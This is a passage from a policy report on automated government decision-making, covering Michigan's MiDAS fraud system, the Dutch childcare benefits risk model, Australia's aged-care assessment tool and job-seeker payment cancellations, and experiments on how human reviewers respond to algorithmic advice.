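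On a related issue, the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in 2025 that Alabama could not make unemployment applicants finish the state's own review process before suing over delays in it (Buehler, 2025, *Justices Knock Ala. For Immunizing State Officials*).

### When a contractor acts for the state

A private company can be liable under Section 1983 for violating constitutional rights only if its conduct counts as the state's. Courts may consider whether the company performed a traditional government function, whether the government compelled its actions, or how closely the two worked together. Selling ordinary office software to an agency would probably not be enough.

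FAST adapted its commercial software for MiDAS, configured almost all of the system and trained the agency's staff. It also agreed that the letter templates would comply with state and federal rules on delivery. CSG managed the project and helped write the request for bids, which called for decisions to be made without staff. If the employer did not respond and the person gave no credible figures, CSG recommended spreading the person's earnings over the quarter.

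CSG had also urged the agency to make clear in the questionnaire that it was about fraud, but the agency ignored this advice. A jury could therefore have concluded that CSG caused some of the faults and criticized others. Witnesses disagreed about whether FAST's employees had helped write the forms.

Both companies argued that they were not state actors and that the agency had made the decisions. FAST also argued that MiDAS was not a "person" that could be sued, a point the Sixth Circuit had already answered by writing that "MiDAS did not create itself." The District Court rejected the state-actor argument and left causation for a jury. A company can share responsibility if it could foresee that the agency would act on its advice or use the system it had built.

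Private companies do not get qualified immunity in such cases, but they can argue that they relied in good faith on the law in force at the time. The court thought FAST could not make that argument because Michigan law already required human representatives to examine claims. It also thought FAST could not defend itself by saying it had followed the agency's orders.

The four plaintiffs dropped the case in January 2024 (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*), and no jury heard their claims. They received $180,000 in total, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Lawyers for both companies said the companies would have won at trial. The 2021 ruling can therefore help people bring a vendor before a jury, but it does not establish that either company was liable. Section 1983 concerns the vendor's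 conduct, whereas EU product liability depends on whether the product was defective.

### What the settlement came to per person

The agency initially estimated that more than 40,000 people had been affected, according to MIRS. More than nine in ten of them received nothing from the $20 million *Bauserman* settlement. The roughly 3,000 who qualified received an average of about $6,700 before legal fees.

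The $500 understates what the state paid back, because it had already refunded money to many of the people it had wrongly accused. Some of the 40,000 may also have committed fraud and deserved no compensation. The settlement comes to about $295 for each of the 67,740 fraud findings, but one person could have several findings. Neither figure is a good measure of how well the money covered people's losses, which Carr reports included repossessed cars, foreclosed homes and bankruptcies.

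The agency later faced another class action for demanding back benefits more than a year after it had paid them during the pandemic. The $55 million settlement bars it from collecting an overpayment until the person has used up their rights of appeal, according to MIRS's *Preliminary OK given to $55M settlement in UIA collection case*. This protects people who contest a debt, but it would have done less for Cahoo, because her 30 days to appeal ran out before she knew she had anything to appeal.

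## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where officials reviewed what a risk model selected

Dutch childcare benefit covers part of what parents spend on registered daycare. Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits office, pays it in advance, usually before checking the claim, and calculates the final amount after the year ends. From 2011 the office focused increasingly on fraud, partly because of political choices, and it went on to wrongly reclaim money from tens of thousands of parents. From 2013 it also used a self-learning risk model to choose applications for officials to check. The model did not calculate debts, as Australia's software did, or find people guilty of fraud, as Michigan's did.

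### How the model ranked applications

The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated the model using the office's documents and staff statements. It published the results in July 2020 as *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its risk score. Training produced a scorecard, which listed several dozen indicators and the points for each possible answer. One indicator was the distance from the family's home to the daycare centre. Another was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which made a nine-point difference on the May 2018 scorecard. The total gave each application a risk score between 0 and 1.

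The office's director told the regulator that not being Dutch raised the risk but could not produce a high score without other indicators. Even so, it could cause one application to rank above an otherwise identical one.

Each month the model scored all the applications, and officials reviewed the 100 with the highest scores. Software turned the draft decisions on the rest into formal ones. The same system therefore made automated decisions about most parents and provided decision support for a few. The office had described the selection slightly differently to the National Ombudsman, saying that officials in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8 and then those with the next highest scores.

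Nationality has some relevance to eligibility, because foreign parents qualify for the benefit only if they live in the country lawfully. But none of the indicators covered residence status. The regulator concluded that the office could have used less intrusive information and that the nationality indicator was discriminatory. The office dropped it in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors.

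### What the reviewing officials could see

An official reviewing a selected application could look through the parent's data, contact the parent or ask for documents. The office could withhold the payment in the meantime. If the official approved the application, the office paid the benefit with any arrears, so officials could clear people whom the model had wrongly selected.

The officials who reviewed the selected applications could not see which indicators had produced the risk score. The tax authority confirmed in writing that the official handling a case did not know why the system had selected it. Parents who asked what was wrong with their applications often got no answer, according to *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International's study of the model.

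If officials had seen the model's indicators, one of them might have objected to the use of nationality, but they still would not have seen how the model treated the parents it did not select. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch parents apply, and one application in ten in each group contains a small error. The model sends officials 50 Dutch and 200 non-Dutch applications, and one in ten of these contains an error in both groups. Officials who find every error in the applications they receive will catch 5 Dutch parents and 20 non-Dutch parents.

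All 25 findings are correct, and a second official would confirm every one. Yet a non-Dutch parent with an error was four times as likely to be caught as a Dutch parent with one. No reviewer saw the files of the other 95 Dutch parents with errors, and those parents kept their money.

Later training could make this worse. If the office labels unchecked applications as correct in the training data, errors will appear four times as common among non-Dutch parents, and the retrained model will be more likely to select their applications.

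### Checking the selection as well as the case

Detecting this kind of discrimination requires comparing how often the model selects people from different groups. It also requires officials to check a random sample of applications, including ones with low scores, to find out whether the groups really differ in how often they make errors. A caseworker reviewing a single file can't do either, so people with access to the whole system and the authority to change it or switch it off should do both before the model is used and regularly afterwards.

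The regulator found the nationality indicator by examining eight scorecards and the model's training results. The tax authority said the indicator dated from 2013, but nobody had documented the training before March 2016, so the regulator could confirm its use only from then on. The regulator had also lost time because the tax authority misleadingly told it in July 2017 that nationality was not a criterion for selecting people for extra checks. The director of the benefits office admitted in April 2019 that this answer had not been entirely complete.

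In August 2025 the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, urged the tax authority in *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025) to plan tests of all its automated selection tools. The tests were to cover Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The regulator received the plan that December, according to its *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), more than seven years after the office had removed the nationality indicator.

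Doing without checks also has drawbacks. The benefits office stopped its intensive checks in 2020 because of the scandal and began reintroducing them in stages in 2025, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026). The government says it cannot estimate how much it loses to fraud and error. Random checks would help estimate these losses and test for discrimination.

### Causes other than the model

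Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, found that the risk model did not treat dual nationality as a risk factor. The model counted a Dutch citizen with a second nationality as Dutch. Many accounts still blame the algorithm for the whole scandal. In a 2026 commentary, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh wrote that a self-learning system wrongly accused about 35,000 families and treated dual nationality as a risk factor. The benefits office did unlawfully keep records of second nationalities, which may explain the confusion.

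Amnesty's answers to common questions about the study, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), described the model as a small but important part of the scandal. Its press release, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), put more weight on the model and described discrimination as central to the model's design. The regulator's evidence supports the finding of discrimination but does not show that the model caused most of the harm.

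The model's role also appears limited when its selections are compared with the number of victims. At 100 applications a month, it would have selected about 8,400 from 2013 to 2019. Even if each selection had wronged a different parent, that would be less than a fifth of the 43,753 parents whom the government had recognised as victims by the end of 2025. The comparison is rough, because the rule about scores above 0.8 may have sent officials more than 100 applications in some months.

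The repayment rules explain much more of the damage. The office could reclaim the entire benefit if the daycare contract lacked a signature, or if parents paid their own share late or not in full. For a low-income family with €10,000 in daycare costs, the benefit could cover up to 96%, which left the parents to pay €400. If they paid only €300, they could have to return all €9,600. A high-income family with the same costs received about €3,330, so it had much less to lose.

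Another rule made these debts harder to repay. If parents the office had labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, it assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and no longer let them pay in instalments. Amnesty International reports that the office used this threshold simply to get through thousands of requests for payment plans faster. The office also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to pursue weak cases.

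Other families came under scrutiny through group investigations. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team to tackle organised fraud, after a criminal gang had brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. The team mostly investigated daycare organisations, so parents could come under suspicion because of the daycare they used. The benefits office also searched its records by nationality for signs of organised fraud. In 2017 the National Ombudsman found that the office had been disproportionately harsh to 232 families in one group investigation.

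From November 2013 to February 2020, the tax authority also kept a blacklist of suspected and confirmed fraud, called FSV, which listed at least 244,273 people. Staff used it when they assessed benefit applications, decided on fines and built risk models, so an unproven suspicion from one procedure could affect someone in another.

The Council of State, the highest court for benefits cases, accepted for years that the law required full repayment. In October 2019 it changed its position and ruled that the office could reclaim less. Until then, even a careful official who found only a minor mistake had little legal room to reduce the amount. The repayment rules largely determined how much a family owed for a mistake after the model had helped select them for a check.

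### Who answered for it

The finance minister was legally responsible for the office's use of personal data. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) imposed fines totalling €2.75 million for storing second nationalities, using nationality as an indicator in the risk model and using it in fraud investigations. In 2022 the regulator imposed a further fine of €3.7 million over the blacklist. The ministry had already accepted the regulator's conclusions in July 2020, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). Because the fines moved public money from one budget to another, they mattered more as official findings than as a financial penalty.

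A parliamentary committee investigated the wider scandal in 2020 and called the treatment of parents an unprecedented injustice. It blamed the government, Parliament and the courts. A second parliamentary inquiry examined Dutch fraud policy more broadly and also criticised all three in its February 2024 report.

Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, two months before an election. Rutte stayed on as caretaker and then led the next government.

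Nobody faced criminal charges over the office's treatment of parents. The finance ministry reported its own tax authority to prosecutors in May 2020 for suspected discrimination and extortion by officials, but in January 2021 the Public Prosecution Service decided not to open an investigation. Dutch case law protects the State from prosecution. To convict an official of this form of extortion, prosecutors must prove that the official knew the money was not owed, which is difficult when the courts had accepted the demands. Claimants in Australia similarly had to prove knowledge for misfeasance.

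### Compensation and its delays

Parents can recover what the office wrongly took from them. They also receive 25% of that amount for financial damage and €500 for each half-year that the problem lasted, and every recognised victim gets at least €30,000. Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) and Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to Parliament, give the position at the end of 2025:

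| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Parents who applied | 69,577 |
| Parents recognised as victims | 43,753 |
| Average award after the main assessment | about €40,400 |
| Spending so far | about €6.9 billion |
| Total budget | €11.3 billion |
| Court orders to decide a case by a deadline | 17,937 |
| Orders whose deadline the agency missed | 14,083 |

These payments are far larger per person than those in Australia or Michigan, but they make up only about €1.7 billion of the spending. The programme also pays off debts, supports families and compensates children and former partners.

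The compensation agency also had a problem with quick checks. It rejected 14,805 parents after a short initial test but later recognised them as victims in the full assessment. They make up about a third of all recognised victims. The ministry says the results differ because the full assessment allows more time, uses more information and gives parents more room to tell their story.

The agency had finished almost all of these assessments by the end of 2025, but many parents are still waiting for money for further losses, such as a home or a job. About 19,000 had applied by March 2026, and 3,300 had received compensation, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). About 9,000 were waiting for an older commission that would have needed another 15 years to reach them all, so the government asked them to choose one of two faster routes.

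Four in five victims choose the slower of these, which is run by the foundation SGH. Victims tell their story before SGH assesses the damage. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* reported that SGH was completing about 300 claims a month and needed to complete at least 675 a month for the government to meet its end-of-2027 target. ANP's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* reported that the government was expected to miss that target.

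The State's liability may also extend beyond the parents. On 25 November 2026 the District Court of The Hague held it liable for harm to the three children of one victim. Their mother had received €197,092, and the children had received between €6,000 and €8,000 each under a separate scheme, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. The court held that the benefit rules protect only the parent who applies, but that the State must also consider children's interests and could have foreseen that the mounting debts would hurt the whole family.

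The court treated the family as exceptional because the office had reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 over eight benefit years, though part of that was justified. Other children would have to show that the State had been careless towards them too, and which of their losses the scandal had caused. On 3 December, members of Parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government about the ruling (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

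## Australia's home-care assessment tool that assessors could not override

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set how much government-funded care older Australians can receive at home. An assessor still interviews each person but has no legal power to replace a result they think is wrong, whereas Dutch officials could clear a parent whom the risk model had wrongly selected. The software, called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), is used for Support at Home, a programme that pays for help such as cleaning, food preparation and gardening so that people can stay out of nursing homes. More than 390,000 people had this support at the end of June 2026, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

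### From the interview to a funding level

Outside organisations carry out the assessments under five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion, according to the Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged care single assessment system*. The assessor asks about the person's physical, cognitive and social needs and, where relevant, adds one or more of 11 clinical tests, such as those for mobility, memory or depression. Weisenberger (2026) reports in *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable* that one in four applicants are interviewed by phone and never meet their assessor.

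One algorithm then turns the answers into a funding level, and another sets the person's priority in the queue. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), internal papers released under freedom of information law, describes three layers in the funding algorithm. The first covers what the person can do, and the second covers how well they are managing with the help they have. The third covers "compounding factors", complications that set the person apart from others with similar abilities and help, and uses regression equations to give each factor a weight estimated from data. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but not the equations.

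The eight funding levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A person placed one level too low loses between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, and the loss is largest for someone placed at level 7 instead of level 8.

Priority matters too, because the funding doesn't start at once. More than 106,000 people were waiting for approved help at the end of June, and figures from earlier in the year showed that over 6,400 had died while waiting. These deaths show how much a person's place in the queue can matter, but they are not evidence against the algorithm, because a shortage of funded care would leave people waiting under any ranking. One family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months, according to Social Mag's *Aide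 à domicile* (2026).

Anyone who disagrees with their level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. About 800 people had asked for a review by April 2026, and Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that requests had risen nearly sixfold. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 pace of more than 200,000 a year, fewer than one applicant in a hundred would have asked for a review. But people often don't know the reasoning behind their score, so many could not tell whether they had grounds to object. The reviewer can correct a wrong answer on the form, but if the answers are right and the result still looks wrong, the reviewer presumably has to follow the same rules as the assessor.

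### How assessors lost the override

A Senate inquiry heard that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The department was still explaining the limits to assessors on 31 October 2025, the day before the new system started. In talking points for phone calls to the assessment organisations, officials wrote that assessors must accept the tool's result whenever they recommend ongoing home support.

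Section 78 of the Aged Care Act 2024 lets an official, the assessment delegate, decide a person's level, but only by the criteria in the rules. Section 81-10 of the rules sets the criteria for each level. The department concluded from these provisions that assessors could not recommend, and delegates could not approve, any ongoing level other than the one the tool produced.

| Part of the assessment | What the assessor can do |
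|---|---|
| Answers on the form | Enter them, using clinical judgement. A delegate can request a correction within 42 days of the decision |
| Ongoing home-support level | Accept the tool's result |
| Priority for Support at Home | Accept the tool's result |
| Restorative, end-of-life or transition care | Override the tool |
| Residential care | Override the tool, unless also recommending ongoing home support |
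| Support plan | Prepare it with the older person, within the limits of the result |

Assessors could still change a level using the software's override function, although they had no legal power to do so. The software prompted users to give a reason, and the department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessors' employers through their contracts.

Sterz and colleagues would say that these assessors lack causal power, even if they know that a result is wrong and want to correct it. They can influence the result only through the answers they enter. An assessor who expects the tool to underrate someone's needs may be tempted to record worse problems than they saw, which would make the data less reliable and the results less consistent.

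### The department's case for a binding result

The department argues that people with similar needs should get similar funding. It says aged-care money is limited and standardisation helps share it consistently and fairly. The concern is reasonable because two assessors can judge the same person differently, and an override might favour applicants with persistent relatives. But the algorithm only ensures that the same answers lead to the same funding level, so a person's funding still depends on which assessor visits if two assessors would fill in the form differently.

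In October 2025 officials also prepared a reply for anyone who asked how they could trust the algorithm when assessors could no longer override it. They cited the clinical judgement assessors use when filling in the form and the 22,000 assessments the algorithm was based on. Those assessments came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023.

The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data for the department, and its report is among the released papers. Taylor Fry assessed whether the data were fit for building a system that would run alongside human funding assessments in 2024–25. The review did not cover whether such a system would work well enough to replace the human decision-maker. Taylor Fry also thought it prudent to run a funding algorithm for a period without letting it affect anyone's funding.

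The trial's 22,002 assessments provided relatively little information about some conditions. Fewer than 3% included the depression scale or either of the two incontinence scales, so there were at most about 660 results for each. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few participants met the criteria for those tests. Assessors also rarely used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

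A larger body of evidence came later from the 2024–25 assessments, which the department says informed changes to the funding algorithm. But more assessments cannot settle whether the levels are right. As Hindustan Times explains, the best test would follow people after their assessments to see what care they needed and whether it led to good results, and nobody has published such a study. Experts instead used people's assessment answers to estimate how much support those people would need. An algorithm built on those estimates can at best reproduce the experts' opinions, including their mistakes.

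The same article argues that the error rates of the 11 tests compound when the tool combines them. They can, but independent errors can also partly cancel out, so the number of tests alone doesn't show that the tool is inaccurate. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the system, said she felt "fury" that the government had come to use it as a prescriptive algorithm.

### The Ombudsman's findings

Commonwealth Ombudsman Iain Anderson announced an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called human oversight, transparency and review essential to protecting older people. Anderson published his report on 26 October and found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

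Some of Anderson's criticisms would apply even if every result were correct. The department had not checked that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications and had not enforced the quality controls in their employers' contracts, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*. It also made too little use of complaints to detect faults. Anderson wrote that the department did not understand key parts of the legal framework it had created and might still not understand them, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

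He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, one on explaining automated decisions and opening their rules to experts, and the other on a body to audit them. He said that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, a departmental official had written in an internal email that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions can be accurate, because regression equations are fairly easy to check for anyone who has them, but the public didn't have them. The department released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, and Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

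Anderson replied that the trials and consultations had concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Government statements had given the impression that they covered the current model. This weakens the department's case considerably. Assessors could override results under the old arrangements, so the trials could show that the tool gave useful advice, but not that it was safe to make that advice binding.

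Orange City Life reports that Anderson described many outcomes as inappropriate, but he did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has collected more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. These show that errors occur but not how often, and providers have a financial interest in higher funding levels. To measure the error rate, clinicians could assess a random sample of applicants without seeing the tool's results, then compare their assessments with the tool's. Anderson considered an independent clinical evaluation justified.

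The most important of his ten recommendations was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

### The Senate committee and the route planned for January 2027

A Senate committee backed the Ombudsman on this point in November 2026. Its interim report on Support at Home made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms during assessments. It also asked the department to review the share of costs that people pay themselves, which ranges from 5% to 80%. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) had listed long waits, flaws in the tool and the structure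 of these payments among the features that too often speed up older people's decline.

Rebekha Sharkie, a member of the House of Representatives, told Parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, blamed providers' lack of capacity. If Rae is right, a shortage of money was not the main limit on care that year, though higher levels of care would still cost the government more as providers expanded.

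In July, Rae promised to add human oversight for contested results (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The government now expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. Assessors will be able to refer a result they consider wrong to the department, but still won't be able to change it themselves. Anderson doubted this would be enough.

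The difference between an override and a referral matters most to someone whose condition is deteriorating. With an override, the assessor who has just seen the person can correct the level of support before the decision goes out. A referral adds a stage in which an official who has not met the person must decide whether the case is exceptional. Referrals do, however, collect the difficult cases in one place, where the department can compare them and spot a recurring fault.

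The government has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority. It plans to publish the report in the first half of 2027, more than a year after the tool began setting people's funding.

### When a computer's output counts as a decision

In the aged-care system a delegate formally makes each decision, so an applicant has a person's decision to challenge. It is less certain that there is a decision to challenge when software acts alone. The leading Australian case is *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), in which a letter from the tax office appeared to let a taxpayer settle his debt, including interest, by paying about A$839,000 before a deadline. He paid, but the tax office then said it had not waived the interest. An officer had entered details into a computer template and had not checked the letter it produced.

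Two of the three Federal Court judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. The letter expressed a conclusion that nobody had reached. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, saying that decisions made without human thought were becoming ordinary and that the law's idea of a decision had to adapt. He was also concerned that, if no official had thought about what a letter said, the majority's view would let an agency disown it even when a person had relied on it.

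Parliament can avoid the problem with a deeming provision, which names an official as the legal decision-maker. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 does this for benefits by naming the head of the department, known as the Secretary. But a deeming provision only establishes whose decision it was, so it does not satisfy a legal requirement that somebody exercise judgement.

### Job seekers whose payments software cancelled

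The limits of deeming matter for a second Australian system, the Targeted Compliance Framework. It enforces the "mutual obligations", such as job searches and appointments, that people must meet to keep their unemployment benefits. From April 2022 the law gave officials more discretion. When someone missed an obligation, officials had to decide whether the person had a reasonable excuse and, if not, consider whether cancelling the payment was the right response.

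Nobody added the second step to the software, so the system cancelled the payment automatically once an official found no reasonable excuse. According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, one reason was that the change in the law was not supposed to require new systems. Officials also wrongly assumed that the people drafting the change knew how the software worked.

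The error went unnoticed for 17 months, until outside lawyers found it in September 2023 while advising on something else. The employment department then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations. By then the system had cancelled 964 payments, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025). The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* counts another 45 people whose payments ended automatically under a different section. The government paused cancellations under that section in September 2024.

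Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Finds Cancellation of Income Support Payments Under Target Compliance Framework* explains that Anderson found the cancellations under section 42AF(2) of the Act unlawful. The software had stopped officials from exercising their discretion, and they had not tried to. He also found that a legal safeguard for job seekers who use digital tools still did not exist more than three years later. The employment department accepted the recommendations addressed to it in his second report on the cancellations, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025).

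The officials in this case and the aged-care assessors did much the same thing: each judged part of the case and entered the answer, and software determined the consequence. But Parliament had told the officials to decide whether to cancel a benefit, so using software that skipped this step was unlawful. The aged-care rules leave assessors no such choice, so on the department's reading an assessor who changes the level acts without authority. A court can therefore protect a discretion that software has removed, but it can do much less when the rules themselves remove it, so legislation is the main way to restore the assessors' power.

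### The bills of 2026

In June 2026, Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, championed the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill, according to HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026). The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believe the tool has underestimated a person's needs or priority. The Senate passed it on 2 July with support from the Greens, the Coalition and the independent David Pocock, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). Labor, which governs with a majority in the House of Representatives, opposed it. Assessors still had no override when Anderson reported in late October, and the Senate committee was still asking for one in November.

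The bill is narrower than Anderson's proposal in that it covers only results that are too low. This would protect applicants from an assessor who wanted to reduce their funding, but it would also mean that overrides could only increase spending. If assessors moved 10,000 people up one level in a year, the extra funding would be roughly A$96 million for a full year, because the average gap between levels is about A$9,600. This is a small part of an aged-care budget that Rae puts at A$44 billion, although the cost would grow as more people entered the programme.

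A bill from Kate Chaney, an independent member of the House of Representatives, would apply beyond aged care, including to systems that have not yet been the subject of an inquiry. Like the aged-care bill, her Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill needs Labor's votes to pass the House.

A bill on Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, was also before Parliament in 2026. It would move in the opposite direction by letting computers make "evaluative determinations", which call for judgement. New Zealand has its own benefits bill, the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill, while its Law Commission is still reviewing how the whole government should use automated decisions.

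The disability bill could have the greatest effect on what people can challenge. The job seekers' cancellations were unlawful because the Act required an official to consider each case. If a statute gives that task to a computer, a disabled person could no longer object merely because no human had considered their case. They could still argue that the result was wrong or that the software had misapplied the law.

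## What experiments show about people who review algorithmic advice

The proposal to let Australian aged-care assessors overrule their software assumes that they would mostly do so when it was wrong. Researchers have tested this kind of assumption by recording when people follow a machine's advice and when they reject it. Some reviewers accept wrong results (automation bias), while others ignore good advice, often after seeing the software make a mistake (algorithm aversion). People may also follow advice mainly when it fits what they already believe (selective adherence).

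### When a second look reduces errors

Reviewers can correct the software's errors, but they can also change results that were right. Suppose a share e of the results is wrong. Reviewers correct a share d of these and spoil a share f of the right ones. The error rate after review is then:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term counts the errors reviewers miss, and the second counts the errors they introduce. The table applies the formula to 10,000 cases, with reviewers who correct 40% of wrong results (d = 0.4) and make 2% of right ones wrong (f = 0.02). These inputs are illustrative and do not come from any agency.

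| Software's error rate (e) | Errors before review | Corrected | Created | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 198 | 258 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 160 | 1,360 |

If the algorithm's error rate is 5%, reviewers who read 10,000 files change 390 results but reduce the number of errors by only ten. An agency that counted only the changes would think the review was working well. If the error rate is 1%, the same reviewers more than double the number of errors.

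Review reduces errors only if reviewers change more wrong results than right ones. At a 5% error rate, the software produces 19 right results for every wrong one, so reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong result as a right one. The required ratio rises as the software becomes more accurate, which makes it harder to meet.

A low override rate is also hard to interpret. In Poland, job-centre clerks rarely changed the profile that software had assigned to an unemployed person. They therefore corrected few errors, but this alone doesn't prove automation bias, because most of the profiles may have been right.

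The formula counts all errors equally, although a wrongful refusal usually does more harm than a small overpayment. If reviewers mainly reverse wrongful refusals and their own mistakes are mainly small overpayments, the review may be worthwhile even if the total number of errors barely changes. The formula also uses the same d and f for everyone, but selective adherence would make them differ between groups of applicants.

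### Advice that fits what people already think

In a series of Dutch experiments, participants assessed a teacher using a performance prediction that contradicted other evidence. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and a human expert for others. Participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. This comparison cannot show whether participants relied too much on both sources.

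A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The pattern did not appear in a later experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, who took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. The scandal may have made them more alert to discrimination.

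In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen studied 124 Dutch police officers, who completed 294 scenarios about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. Officers chose between two locations on the offenders' possible escape routes, and a mock AI system recommended one of them. The researchers knew from interviews which location officers would normally prefer. For example, officers expect offenders to leave by the highway after a cash-machine robbery.

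In the study by Selten and colleagues, officers trusted the recommendation more when it matched their professional judgement, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of trust raised the odds that they would follow the recommendation by about 28%. The researchers concluded that automation bias appears to be less of a risk in frontline work, but they did not measure whether the officers chose correctly. Experienced officers may be right to distrust advice that contradicts what they have learned on the job. In a benefits office, however, trusting advice that fits one's own judgement could lead a caseworker to accept a wrong fraud score because it confirmed a suspicion.

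### Overseers and a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals, recruited in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. Professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well on the sums or repaid more.

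About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that did not use either characteristic. The researchers told people which AI they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Those users still followed its recommendations as often as users of the fair AI followed theirs.

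Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. Those who used the fair AI did not favour women but still favoured Germans, while those who used the generic AI favoured men. The professionals' stated preferences also affected their choices, about equally whether they used the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI.

The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. Its experiment supports the first claim better than the second. The AI did not decide alone in any group, so the results do not directly show whether people reduced or increased its discrimination. People probably reduced it. Even when the AI's overall grades favoured an applicant by two points, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, whereas the AI alone would presumably have done so every time.

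But professionals also weakened the good advice. Most of them would have earned more by always following either AI, and as a group they earned no more with AI than without it.

### A software fault on a child welfare hotline

The strongest field evidence that staff can catch a machine's mistakes comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county gave its child welfare hotline staff a tool that scored each family's risk from 1 to 20. Staff used the score, the caller's account and the family's records to decide whether to investigate. The tool labelled some of the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate those.

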